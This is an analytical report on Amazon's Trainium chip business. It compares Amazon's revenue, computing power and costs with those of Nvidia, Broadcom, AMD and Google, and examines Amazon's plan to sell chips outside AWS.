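Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026. Broadcom (2026), which develops custom chips with Google and other large companies, reported $16.7 billion of AI chip revenue for the three months to 2 August. AMD's data center sales reached a record $8.5 billion in the third quarter, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026).

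Amazon's $25 billion run rate equals $6.25 billion a quarter. Jassy estimates that it would be $50 billion, or $12.5 billion a quarter, if Amazon sold this year's chips instead of renting them out.

| Business | Quarter ended | Revenue | What the figure counts | Multiple of Amazon's $6.25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, data center | October 2026 | $107.6 billion | GPUs, CPUs, networking, some software and cloud services | 17.2 |
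| Broadcom, AI chips | August 2026 | $16.7 billion | Custom accelerators and networking | 2.7 |
| AMD, data center | September 2026 | $8.5 billion | Server CPUs and AI GPUs | 1.4 |
| Amazon, chips business | June 2026 | About $6.25 billion | Mostly rent for machines with Amazon's chips | 1.0 |
| Amazon, if it sold its chips | Average for 2026 | About $12.5 billion | Hypothetical sales, mostly to AWS | 2.0 |

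AMD's product mix is the closest to Amazon's, since both include general-purpose processors and AI accelerators, but AMD doesn't report sales of the two separately. Epoch AI estimated that GPUs made up between 35% and 53% of AMD's data center revenue in the third quarter of 2025. The same shares today would give AMD $3.0 billion to $4.5 billion of AI GPU sales a quarter. The figure is probably toward the lower end, because AMD's server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled over the year, while the whole segment grew by 97%. If Trainium accounts for, say, $15 billion of Amazon's $25 billion annual run rate, it brings in $3.75 billion a quarter, about as much as AMD's GPUs.

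The quarters in the table don't cover the same months, which makes Amazon look a little smaller than it is. Nvidia's total revenue in the previous quarter, which overlaps better with Amazon's, was $96.2 billion. If data centers accounted for the same 93% of that revenue, Nvidia's data center business was about 14 times the size of Amazon's chips business.

Amazon's chip revenue is growing at a triple-digit rate, but so are Nvidia's data center revenue, which rose by 110% in a year, and Broadcom's AI chip revenue, which rose by 221%. Triple-digit growth could be as low as 100%, and Amazon is gaining on Nvidia only if its chip revenue is growing by more than 110%. Even if Amazon's chip revenue kept growing by 25% a quarter, as it did in the spring, and Nvidia's by 20%, Amazon would need about 17 years to catch up.

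### The "top three" claim

After giving the $50 billion estimate in April, Jassy called Amazon's chip business "one of the top three data center chip businesses in the world", qualifying the claim with "as best as we can tell" (Amazon).

The claim is false for revenue the companies have actually earned. Amazon ranks fourth in the table, and might rank lower if Intel, which also sells server processors, were included. The later date of AMD's quarter doesn't explain its lead, because another 25% of growth over the summer would have taken Amazon to only about $7.8 billion, compared with AMD's $8.5 billion.

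Jassy's claim holds on hypothetical sales, and in April it understated Amazon's rank, which would have been second. Broadcom's AI chip revenue grew by 54% in the quarter to August, so it must have been about $10.8 billion in the quarter before, less than Amazon's hypothetical $12.5 billion. Broadcom has since moved ahead and forecasts $21.7 billion for the quarter to 1 November. It will report the result on 9 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Revenue Climbs 103% to $115.8 Billion; Broadcom AI Revenue Jumps 221%* (2026).

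Amazon therefore now ranks third on this measure, and would fall behind AMD only if its chips would sell for less than $34 billion a year. But Amazon's figure is for hypothetical sales, mainly to itself, while the figures for AMD and Broadcom are for actual sales to other companies.

Google's TPU complicates the ranking because Google doesn't report TPU revenue separately. Google designs the chip's overall architecture, and Broadcom does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Broadcom's $16.7 billion therefore already includes TPUs, so listing both companies would count the same chips twice.

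Epoch AI estimates that custom accelerators have made up 65% to 70% of Broadcom's AI chip revenue, and the bank HSBC forecast that Google would account for 78% of the custom-chip part in 2026. Those shares imply that Google paid Broadcom roughly $8.5 billion to $9.1 billion for TPUs in the latest quarter, leaving Broadcom with about $8 billion in other AI chip revenue. Google could presumably charge outside buyers more than it pays Broadcom, so its chip business would be larger than that payment on Jassy's hypothetical basis, and perhaps larger than Amazon's. Amazon therefore stays in the top three on hypothetical sales whether TPUs count toward Google or Broadcom.

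### Counting chips and computing power

Revenue depends on prices, and an AI chip that does the same amount of work can have very different prices depending on who sells it and to whom. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a Trainium2 chip costs Amazon about $4,000. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so production costs are about a quarter of its revenue. At that margin, the chip would sell for about $16,000. At the 60% margin that Epoch AI estimates for Broadcom's work on the TPU, it would sell for about $10,000.

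Counting chips avoids the problem of price, but it treats a less powerful chip as equal to a more powerful one. For example, Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own AI chips, but Epoch AI thinks most of them have a small fraction of the computing power of an H100, the Nvidia GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures chips in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. About one and a half Trainium2 chips make one H100-equivalent. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, which comes to about 930,000 H100-equivalents.

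Epoch AI estimates that the chip designers it tracks had together sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up less than 5% of that. In its production data, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of total computing power at over 60%, or more than 12 million H100-equivalents.

| Measure | Amazon | Nvidia | Amazon as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, to about the end of 2025 | 1.4 million Trainium2 | 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | 20% |
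| H100-equivalents, to about the end of 2025 | 0.93 million | More than 12 million | Less than 8% |
| Latest quarterly revenue | $6.25 billion | $107.6 billion | 6% |
| Hypothetical quarterly sales | $12.5 billion | $107.6 billion | 12% |

The 20% in the first row is a little generous to Amazon. The figure for Nvidia comes from its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and it stops in October 2025 and leaves out sales to China. (Hopper is the H100's generation and Blackwell the one after it.)

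Amazon's rank among Nvidia's rivals is less certain. Epoch AI says that Google and Amazon make up much of the computing power that isn't Nvidia's, which would put Amazon third overall. But Epoch's revenue and price estimates for AMD suggest that AMD is close to Amazon. AMD sold about $5 billion of AI GPUs in 2024, or about 400,000 chips at roughly $12,500 each. Its main product that year, the MI300X, does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as Amazon's Trainium2, so those sales would match about 800,000 Trainium2 chips. AMD sold another $3.8 billion to $5.4 billion of GPUs in the first three quarters of 2025, enough to bring it roughly level with Amazon.

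The Chinese company Huawei isn't far behind either. Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025 add up to about 1.25 million Huawei chips, with the combined computing power of 710,000 Nvidia H100s.

Epoch AI is less confident in its Trainium numbers than in those for any other chip. It first estimated, partly from satellite data on data centers, that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and revised the estimate after Amazon gave a figure of 1.4 million. It left out Trainium3 for lack of evidence. Each Trainium3 is worth about 1.3 H100-equivalents, so Amazon's share could have changed a good deal during 2026.

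H100-equivalents also measure only a chip's rated arithmetic speed. Epoch AI notes that the conversion works best for training, which is usually limited by arithmetic, and less well for work that depends on memory speed. A comparison in H100-equivalents would not have predicted Trainium3's near-tie with the GB300 on AgentX.

### Google's TPU as a rival

Google has gone further than Amazon in replacing Nvidia's chips with its own. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power at the end of 2025 than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, mainly because of the TPU. Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs that year. Most were probably older models, for which Epoch AI estimates median prices of $4,100 and $6,000. At those prices, $12 billion would buy two to three million chips, but the true number would be lower because some were the newer TPUv7, at about $12,000 each. Amazon received about 1.1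 million Trainium2 chips in the same year.

Google also started selling TPUs to other companies before Amazon had committed to doing the same with Trainium. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) names Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as TPU customers. All but Oracle also have large agreements to use Amazon's chips, so Google competes with both Amazon and Nvidia for the same few buyers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, says nearly 100 customers want TPUs and expects TPU revenue to rise substantially in 2027, according to EconoTimes.

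Buyers can already consider a TPU or an AMD GPU if they want an alternative to Nvidia to install in their own buildings, so Amazon will enter that market late.

### How Amazon takes business from Nvidia

Amazon has affected Nvidia so far mainly by needing fewer of its GPUs. When a company uses Claude through Bedrock, Amazon decides which chip produces the answer, and each Trainium chip doing that work replaces part of a GPU that Amazon would otherwise need to buy.

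At the prices above, Trainium2 replaced GPUs worth roughly 6% to 9% of Nvidia's data center sales. Matching the arithmetic of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would have taken about 930,000 H100s, which would have cost $23 billion at $25,000 each. Amazon would probably have bought newer GPUs for part of that capacity. A GB300 does about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so about 370,000 of them would have been enough. They would have cost about $16 billion at roughly $43,000 each, the middle of Epoch AI's estimated range. Nvidia's data center revenue was $247 billion from February 2024 to October 2025, roughly the period in which Amazon received the Trainium2 chips. Nvidia probably lost less than 6% to 9% of its sales, because it could have sold many of those GPUs to other customers while supply was short.

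AWS also rents Trainium to its cloud customers as a cheaper alternative to the Nvidia machines it offers. When a customer chooses Trainium, Nvidia loses a sale only if Amazon then buys fewer GPUs or the customer leaves another cloud that would have bought them. Until recently, this competition was largely over one customer. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis's finding that Anthropic was the only large outside user of Trainium2 and needed much more of it than Amazon's own services did.

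Amazon does not yet compete with Nvidia as a seller of hardware. It plans to start supplying Trainium outside its own cloud in late 2027, and until then much of Nvidia's market is largely out of its reach. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) divides Nvidia's data center revenue into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. Companies in the second group that want their own machines can't buy Trainium, so Amazon can only try to persuade them to rent from AWS instead.

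Nvidia's revenue from data center customers other than hyperscalers grew by 195% in a year. Its data center revenue as a whole grew by 110%, so revenue from hyperscalers must have grown by about 71%. Hyperscalers are the companies most likely to design their own chips, and slower growth among them is what one would expect if Trainium and the TPU were replacing some of Nvidia's sales. The gap may also have other causes, such as hyperscalers renting Nvidia GPUs from smaller clouds, which moves those sales to the other group. Hyperscalers still spent about $25 billion more on Nvidia's products than in the same quarter of 2025, an increase four times the quarterly revenue of Amazon's entire chips business.

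Nvidia's size also helps it secure supplies. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Amazon needs manufacturing capacity and memory from some of the same companies, and Nvidia can promise them much larger orders.

### Amazon as Nvidia's customer

Amazon plans to keep using Nvidia's chips. It planned to deploy more than a million Nvidia GPUs starting in 2026, and in December Matt Garman said the company would install two million more over the next two years. Some of those may be part of the earlier plan.

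Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 costs $38,000 to $49,000. Two million GPUs at that price would cost $76 billion to $98 billion, or $9.5 billion to $12.3 billion a quarter. That is well above the $6.25 billion a quarter that Amazon's own chips bring in, and equals 16% to 20% of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue from hyperscalers. Many of the GPUs will be newer and probably more expensive than the GB300. But companies don't always count GPUs the same way. When Huang said Nvidia had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs, he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. If Garman did the same, the total cost would be half as much.

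Slightly under half of the 2.1 million AI chips that Amazon received in the year to April 2026 were not Trainium. If nearly all of those came from Nvidia, Amazon was installing about a million Nvidia GPUs a year, and it now plans to continue at that rate. Trainium seems to be adding to Amazon's total capacity faster than it is reducing its GPU purchases.

Amazon has good reason to keep buying Nvidia's chips. Many AWS customers have software that depends on CUDA, and they could move to another cloud if AWS stopped renting out the latest Nvidia chips. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia's Vera Rubin is shipping at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle's cloud and Nebius. AWS is not on that list. The list may cover only the first deliveries, but a long delay would be a problem for AWS because customers who want the fastest Nvidia hardware could rent it elsewhere.

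Nvidia also pays Amazon. In October, Amazon listed Nvidia among companies that had signed new AWS agreements, but didn't give the terms. Nvidia has its own cloud service, which Epoch AI says runs mostly on hardware that Nvidia sells to other companies and then rents back. The AWS agreement could be such an arrangement, though Nvidia might equally be renting ordinary storage or processors.

The two companies are also working together on future Trainium systems. Amazon says it is designing Trainium4 to support NVLink Fusion, a version of Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip links that other companies can build into their own chips. AWS could then put Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs in racks of the same design, with common power and cooling, and decide later how many of each to install. Nvidia would earn some money even from racks where Trainium had replaced its GPUs. Amazon built Trainium largely to avoid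 depending on Nvidia, but it would still depend on Nvidia for part of the system.

### Huang's challenge to rival chips

In the spring of 2026, Huang said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* that the makers of rival chips could show their chips' performance on SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark but were not doing so. He implied that a company with a better chip than Nvidia's would want to prove it. He was talking about rival chips in general, but it was a fair criticism of Trainium at the time, because outsiders could not check most of Amazon's evidence.

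On 5 November, Shan and colleagues published results for Google's TPUv7 on four models in AgentX. On one of them, GLM-5.2, the TPU produced 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's B200 and B300 and AMD's MI355X when all the chips used 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's chips still produced more tokens per dollar than the TPU when they used 4-bit numbers, with some loss of accuracy. Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results 20 days later, and the chip did much better than Nvidia's GB300 on cost.

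Shan and colleagues report that Nvidia responded to Google's results by assigning engineers and AI agents to work late into the night and on weekends to improve its own score on another model, Qwen3.5. At the prices outside customers pay, Nvidia's first new submission still did worse per dollar than the TPU, by a factor of 1.64 across most of the curve. Shan and colleagues think Nvidia could eventually regain a slight lead there with 4-bit numbers.

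Amazon should expect a similar effort against Trainium3. Trainium3's lead over the GB300 is larger, at about two to one, but that figure relies on SemiAnalysis's estimate of what the chips cost Amazon. Google's 1.64 is stronger evidence against Huang's claim because it uses prices available to customers.

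## Will Amazon sell its chips outside its own cloud?

Amazon says it will start supplying Trainium outside AWS in late 2027, but has disclosed little else. The first sales may be small, because AWS's customers already want more computing than Amazon can provide, and each chip it sells could leave one fewer to rent out.

### From "quite possible" to late 2027

In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, Jassy wrote that it was "quite possible we'll sell racks of [Amazon's chips] to third parties". In June, an AWS executive reportedly confirmed early talks with buyers whose names are not public (Ehsan, 2026, *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies*).

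On the July earnings call, a Morgan Stanley analyst asked when Amazon could sell Trainium to other companies' data centers, and how the return on investment would compare with AWS's usual business. According to Statementdog's transcript, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Jassy replied that more and more customers wanted the chips separately from the cloud, and that there was "a real chance" Amazon would provide them. He didn't answer the question about returns.

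Amazon intends to make Trainium available outside AWS late in 2027. Jassy announced the plan on 29 October, saying that customers kept encouraging it (EconoTimes, *Amazon Plans to Make Trainium Available Beyond AWS in Late 2027*, 2026). On the call that day, he predicted "a very significant business selling chips externally".

Amazon can still change its mind, since it has announced no contract with an outside buyer. But EconoTimes reports that Amazon has already tested Trainium in other companies' data centers.

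### What Amazon has not disclosed

Amazon has not named a price, a buyer, a sales volume or an exact launch date. It is also unclear whether customers would own or lease the machines, and who would operate them. Jassy spoke of "selling" on the call, but "available outside of AWS" could describe a machine that Amazon owns and runs in a customer's building. In that case the customer would still depend on Amazon's staff and software, much as it does in the cloud.

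Amazon will probably supply whole racks, as Jassy suggested in April. Trainium3 needs NeuronLink switches to work in large groups and Nitro cards to reach the wider network, so few buyers could make much use of the chip alone.

Sources disagree about which generation of Trainium Amazon plans to sell outside its cloud. Xie and colleagues write that Jassy confirmed outside sales of Trainium3 on the October call, while Ehsan reports that Amazon named no generation. Jassy did not specify one in the statements quoted above. Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027, at about the same time as the first outside sales.

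If Amazon sold Trainium3, it could keep the newer Trainium4 for AWS. AWS customers had already reserved a "significant chunk" of Trainium4 by April, according to Amazon. Older chips can also hold their value while computing is scarce. Jassy said in October that AWS was charging more for short-term use of previous-generation Trainium machines than it had in the first half of the year.

But by late 2027, Trainium3 will be two years old and Nvidia's Vera Rubin will be well established. By Nvidia's own numbers, Vera Rubin produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3. That comparison presumably uses Amazon's cost for Trainium3, so a buyer who also had to pay Amazon a profit would get even fewer tokens per dollar. Unless Amazon priced it very low, Trainium3 might appeal mainly to companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newest chips.

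### Moving the chip unit out of AWS

Annapurna Labs was part of AWS until December 2025, when Jassy moved it into a new organization under Peter DeSantis. The organization also develops Amazon's largest AI models and its quantum computers. According to Amazon, DeSantis had worked there for more than 27 years and led EC2 when it launched in 2006. *Amazon shakes up its AI leadership* (Nusca, 2025) reported that the change came as Rohit Prasad, who had run the AI model group since 2023, was leaving the company.

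Xie and colleagues trace the plan for outside sales to this reorganization. DeSantis reports to Jassy, and a chip unit with its own profit-and-loss account has reason to seek customers besides AWS. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, has less reason to give up scarce chips so that a potential AWS customer can install them elsewhere. Now that the unit is outside AWS, Jassy can settle such conflicts because he oversees both.

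Jassy gave a different reason at the time. Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025) quotes him on the advantages of "optimizing across models, chips, and cloud software and infrastructure". That reasoning favors fitting the chips more closely to Amazon's own systems, which could make them harder to sell to others. The new structure makes outside sales easier to manage, but there is little evidence that Amazon was already planning them. In September 2026, in its account of DeSantis's talk on chip design, Amazon still presented delivery through the cloud as an advantage, because customers only have to launch an instance.

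Xie and colleagues also see a large opportunity in selling Graviton to outside customers. Amazon's October statement covers only Trainium, but Graviton would in some ways be a simpler product, because a CPU needs no HBM and a lot of ordinary server software already runs on Arm-based processors. There seems to be demand, since Arm has purchase orders through 2027 for its own processor, the AGI CPU, according to EconoTimes. However, Amazon would be competing with Arm, whose designs Graviton is based on.

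### Why Amazon might want to sell

Nvidia's high margin leaves Amazon room to charge much less and still make a large profit on each chip. Xie and colleagues quote Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, as saying "your margin is my opportunity."

Outside sales would also reach customers who want machines in their own buildings. Some have already paid for the space and power, and others have rules about where their data can be kept. Jassy says that about 85% of the world's IT spending is still on-premises rather than in the cloud, though he expects most of it to move over the next 10 to 20 years (Millward). AI computing is probably more concentrated in the cloud than IT spending overall, but Nvidia still took in $47.5 billion last quarter from data center customers other than the hyperscalers. Winning 5% of those sales would bring Amazon about $2.4 billion a quarter, equal to nearly 40% of its current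 quarterly chip revenue.

Google already sells its TPUs outside its own cloud. According to Ehsan, Jassy said in October that only two companies have both a large cloud and a chip good enough to sell externally. Those two are presumably Amazon and Google.

A buyer would also provide the building and the electricity, which take Amazon a long time to prepare. Jassy said in July that AWS starts spending on a data center about two years before it can install servers, but usually buys the servers only a few months ahead. Amazon could sell chips without losing rental income if it had more than its finished data centers could hold, but if chips were scarcer than data center space, it would give up rental income on each one it sold.

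### How a sale would change reported revenue

If Amazon sold its chips, it would record the revenue at once instead of over years of renting them out. At the invented prices used earlier, for example, it could sell 100,000 chips for $10,000 each or rent them out for $4,000 each per year over four years.

| | Sold outright | Rented through AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the first full quarter | $1 billion | $100 million |
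| Annual run rate based on that quarter | $4 billion | $400 million |
| Revenue from the same chips in the next quarter | None | $100 million |
| Revenue over four years | $1 billion | $1.6 billion |

A single large delivery could push the chip business's run rate up by billions of dollars, even if Amazon had no further orders. Rental revenue is much more likely to continue into the next quarter. Once outside sales begin, the run rate will be hard to interpret unless Amazon reports sales and rental revenue separately.

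Amazon would also account for the costs differently. Chips built for sale are inventory, so they wouldn't add to Amazon's capital expenditure, and Amazon would record their full cost when it sold them instead of spreading it over their useful life, as it does with chips it rents out. Ehsan argues that the early cash matters because Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative $42.4 billion in the year to September. If Amazon leases the machines instead of selling them, it may not get the cash or the revenue early.

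### What Amazon could lose

Customers who rent accelerators from AWS also pay it for other services. Jassy describes a cycle in which companies move their data to AWS, run AI models near that data, and then need more storage, networking and CPUs for the AI work (鲍). A company that installs Trainium in its own building may buy those services elsewhere.

Some of the most likely buyers are smaller AI clouds, which compete with AWS by buying accelerators in large numbers and renting them out. On the October call, Jassy contrasted AWS with companies "primarily hosting GPUs or renting short-term data center capacity". If Amazon sold Trainium to such companies, they could rent it to AWS's customers for less than AWS charges. Amazon could refuse to supply them, but would then give up a large part of the market.

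Supporting customers would also be harder. In its own data centers, Amazon chooses the cooling, network and software, and its staff can replace a failed part without the customer noticing. An outside buyer would need manuals, spare parts and years of software updates, and might combine Trainium with equipment that Amazon has never tested. The largest Trainium3 UltraServer also needs liquid cooling, which many data centers lack.

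Amazon has started to address the software part of the problem. It planned to release TorchNeuron, which lets PyTorch programs run on Trainium, under an open-source license on 20 October, nine days before it announced the date for outside sales. Schultz (2026) writes in *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer* that 85% of AI researchers and developers use PyTorch. With the source code, a buyer's engineers can diagnose and fix software faults without waiting for Amazon, though they would still need its help with the hardware.

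The most immediate objection is that Amazon has few chips to spare. Trainium3 was nearly fully subscribed by April. In July, Jassy said customers had reserved most of the capacity AWS was adding in 2027 and quite a bit of 2028's. OpenAI's use of Trainium starts to ramp up in 2027, according to Amazon (2026), so Amazon's obligations to its largest Trainium customers will be growing just as outside sales begin.

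### Chips, memory and racks

Amazon can make only as many Trainium racks as its scarcest component allows. TSMC makes the main processor, as well as the most advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google. "Everybody gets an allocation", Jassy said on the October call. *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Chen, 2026) also links the decision to sell Trainium to TSMC's capacity.

TSMC's revenue in October was 59.7% higher than a year earlier, though part of that may reflect higher prices. Nvidia's data center revenue grew by 110% over roughly the same period, so demand from Nvidia, the largest buyer, may be rising faster than TSMC's output. Selling Graviton would add to the pressure on supply, because TSMC makes both Graviton5 and Trainium3 on 3-nanometer processes.

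A finished processor then needs advanced packaging, which mounts it beside its stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a shared base with much finer wiring than an ordinary circuit board. Other large AI chips need similar packaging, so a shortage of packaging capacity can delay Trainium even when TSMC has made enough processors.

Memory is another limit. Each Trainium3 has four HBM stacks, and Trainium4 is supposed to have twice as much memory per chip, so the same supply would equip about half as many chips. Memory prices have also risen, which is the main reason Amazon raised its capital spending plan for 2026. Micron, one of the suppliers of Trainium3's memory, took in $54.2 billion in its latest reported quarter and forecast about $61.5 billion for the next, EconoTimes reports.

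Server assembly is easier to expand than chip production. Wiwynn, a Taiwanese manufacturer that builds server systems and racks for Amazon, is enlarging its plant in Socorro, Texas. Wiwynn puts its investment there at over $1.6 billion, while an advanced chip factory costs many times as much and takes years to build. Amazon (2026) said in September that the expansion would create nearly 1,000 jobs by the end of 2027, for a total of more than 2,500, and that the plant would employ 4,000 people at full capacity. The expansion should help Amazon turn chips into racks more quickly, but it cannot make up for missing processors or memory. Amazon has not said whether the plant will build racks for outside buyers.

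Amazon's first outside chip sales might be small, judging by its current output. At the rate Jassy gave in October, one accelerator every 14 seconds, Amazon installs about 2.25 million a year. If half of them are Trainium, that is about 1.1 million of its own AI chips. Selling a tenth of those at $10,000 each would bring in $1.1 billion, less than 5% of the chip business's current run rate. At that price, $10 billion in annual sales would require a million chips, nearly all of today's estimated Trainium output. Complete racks would sell for more than the Trainium chips inside them, but Amazon would still need far more supply to build the "very significant business" Jassy described.

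Jassy also said that Amazon would review how it divides chips between AWS and outside buyers "probably every year". That gives Amazon flexibility but creates a risk for buyers. A company that adapts its software to Trainium in 2027 will want to know that it can buy more chips in 2029. Amazon may have to promise that customer several years of supply, as it has already done for Anthropic and OpenAI, and those chips would then be unavailable to AWS.

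## Do the chips pay for Amazon?

Amazon's own chips almost certainly cost it less than the Nvidia GPUs it would otherwise have to buy. Trainium2 alone has saved it roughly $10 billion to $17 billion in purchases, by outside estimates. But Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, and its chips explain only part of AWS's profit.

### Where the saving comes from

When Amazon uses its own accelerators, it avoids paying Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, but it has to fund some of the work that margin covers, such as employing chip designers and writing software. It may also pay a design partner, as Google pays Broadcom. Amazon still pays the margins of TSMC and the memory makers.

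All figures in the example below are invented. Amazon's chip and a supplier's chip do the same amount of work, and each costs $5,000 to manufacture. Designing Amazon's chip costs $1 billion, spread over a million chips. The supplier has a 75% gross margin, so it charges $20,000 per chip.

| Cost per chip (all invented) | Amazon's own chip | Bought chip |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, including memory | $5,000 | $5,000 |
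| Design partner's fee | $1,000 | Included in the price |
| Amazon's design and software | $1,000 | None |
| Supplier's gross profit | None | $15,000 |
| Share of the server and network | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Total before the chip starts work | $15,000 | $28,000 |
| Power, building and staff, per year | $2,500 | $2,500 |

Suppose each chip lasts five years and customers pay for 80% of its hours, or 35,040 hours in total. Over its life, Amazon's chip costs $15,000 plus five years of running costs, or $27,500. That is 78 cents for each hour a customer pays for. The bought chip costs $40,500, or $1.16 an hour. The example leaves out interest, which would widen the gap because the bought chip needs more money upfront.

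| Useful life | Share of hours paid for | Own chip, per paid hour | Bought chip, per paid hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 80% | $0.78 | $1.16 |
| 3 years | 80% | $1.07 | $1.69 |
| 6 years | 80% | $0.71 | $1.02 |
| 5 years | 50% | $1.26 | $1.85 |
| 5 years | 95% | $0.66 | $0.97 |

Amazon's chip is cheaper in every row, and it would cost less per hour even if it lasted only three years and a bought chip lasted five. But weaker demand could erase that advantage. If Amazon could rent out the bought chip for 80% of the hours and its own for only 54%, the two would cost the same per paid hour, and below 54% Amazon's chip would cost more. Demand could be that weak if many customers had software that ran only on Nvidia's chips.

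The saving also depends on volume. If Amazon made 50,000 chips instead of a million, the design cost would rise from $1,000 to $20,000 per chip, and buying chips would be cheaper. The break-even point in this example is about 71,000 chips. Amazon had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by February 2026, so it is probably far past that point, but a smaller cloud company might never reach it.

SemiAnalysis's estimates of $1.05 an hour for Trainium3 and $2.31 for Nvidia's GB300 imply a larger saving than the example does.

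### What Amazon claims, and what outsiders can check

In the April shareholder letter, Jassy predicted that Trainium would save "tens of billions of capex dollars per year" at scale (Amazon). He also expected it to provide an operating margin advantage of "several hundred basis points" (several percentage points) over using other companies' chips for inference. He didn't say when Trainium would reach that scale.

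Trainium2 allows a rough check of the first claim. At the $4,000 per chip that Epoch AI cites, 1.4 million Trainium2 chips cost about $5.6 billion. Nvidia GPUs with the same total computing power would have cost an estimated $16 billion to $23 billion. The difference is $10 billion to $17 billion over roughly 21 months, or $6 billion to $10 billion a year, before subtracting Amazon's design costs. It may be smaller if Amazon could have negotiated a discount on such a large GPU order.

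Trainium3 could save Amazon more. At the current pace of perhaps 1.1 million Trainium chips a year, Amazon would have to save about $18,000 per chip to save $20 billion annually. A GB300 costs around $43,000. Trainium3 does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic but nearly matched the GB300 in SemiAnalysis's test, so each chip might replace $21,500 to $43,000 of GPU purchases. If Trainium3 cost $7,000, as in the invented example, Amazon would save $16 billion to $40 billion a year. Jassy's forecast is therefore plausible, though the savings depend heavily on Trainium3's actual cost.

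The margin claim is harder to check, but the example shows how it could be right even though the cost gap is much larger. Suppose AWS rents out the bought chip for $1.80 an hour and its own for $1.33, which gives customers 35% more work per dollar. Its margin is 36% on the bought chip and 41% on its own, a difference of about 500 basis points. Customers get more than the whole saving, because the price is 47 cents an hour lower while the cost is less than 40 cents lower.

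At these prices, AWS earns 55 cents an hour from its own chip and 64 cents from the bought one, but its own chip costs much less upfront. Annual profit is about 26% of the upfront cost for its own chip, compared with 16% for the bought one. The cheaper chip is therefore better for Amazon when money is the main constraint. If AWS had plenty of money but little electricity, it might prefer the bought chip because it earns more per hour, assuming both use the same power.

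On the October earnings call, Jassy said Amazon's chips helped give it "some structural cost advantages" (Millward). He also credited AWS's practice of owning most of its capacity or holding it on long leases. He said that cloud companies relying on neoclouds, smaller firms that rent out AI computing, had operating margins about 35 percentage points lower than those with long data center leases. That advantage comes from how a company obtains its buildings and capacity, so a cloud company could have it without designing its own chips.

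Jassy also said AI operating margins were "rapidly improving" and "well ahead" of those in AWS's core business at a similar stage. In July he had called them only "a little ahead" (Statementdog). Amazon doesn't publish a margin for its AI business, so outsiders can't tell how high these margins are or how much of the improvement comes from Trainium.

### Why AWS's margin doesn't settle the question

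AWS earned $16.6 billion of operating income on $42.2 billion of sales in the second quarter, a margin of 39.4%. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports operating income of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion for the third quarter, which works out to a margin of 38.6%.

These are high margins, but AWS reached the same level before Trainium2 was widely used. Its margin was 39.5% in the first quarter of 2025, before Project Rainier opened. It fell to 32.9% in the next quarter (Amazon), then recovered over the following year. The chips may have helped the recovery, but they can't explain the earlier peak.

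An accounting gain also raised AWS's second-quarter margin. Amazon has long-term electricity contracts that it must revalue every quarter, and that quarter's revaluation reduced its expenses by about $600 million, mostly in AWS. Chief financial officer Brian Olsavsky said AWS's margin would have risen 5.2 percentage points over the year without the gain, instead of 6.5. That puts the second-quarter margin at about 38.1% without the gain, so the underlying margin may have risen slightly in the third quarter, even though the reported margin fell.

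When an analyst asked in July what was behind the margin, Olsavsky named efficiency gains, better use of server capacity and tight control of fixed costs. Earlier on the call, he had said AWS was making its network more efficient partly by using "lower-cost custom silicon" and custom network gear (Statementdog). He didn't say how much any of these contributed.

It is also hard to tell from AWS's overall margin how profitable its AI business is. AI had a run rate of $25 billion in July, about 15% of AWS's sales. The overall margin would be the same if AI had a poor margin of 10% and the rest of AWS earned about 44%, or if AI had a good margin of 35% and the rest earned about 40%.

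### Why profit can rise while cash falls

When Amazon pays for a server, its free cash flow falls by the full price, but the company spreads the expense over the server's expected life. This yearly expense is called depreciation.

The invented chip costs $15,000, including its share of the server, and depreciates by $3,000 a year over five years. If it brings in $7,000 a year after running costs, its annual profit is $4,000, and Amazon recovers the $15,000 in a little over two years. But if Amazon keeps buying more chips every year, the business as a whole can keep losing cash for longer.

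| Year | Chips bought | Chips running | Profit | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $4,000 | −$8,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | $12,000 | −$9,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | $28,000 | −$11,000 |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | $60,000 | −$15,000 |
| 5 | 8 | 23 | $92,000 | $41,000 |

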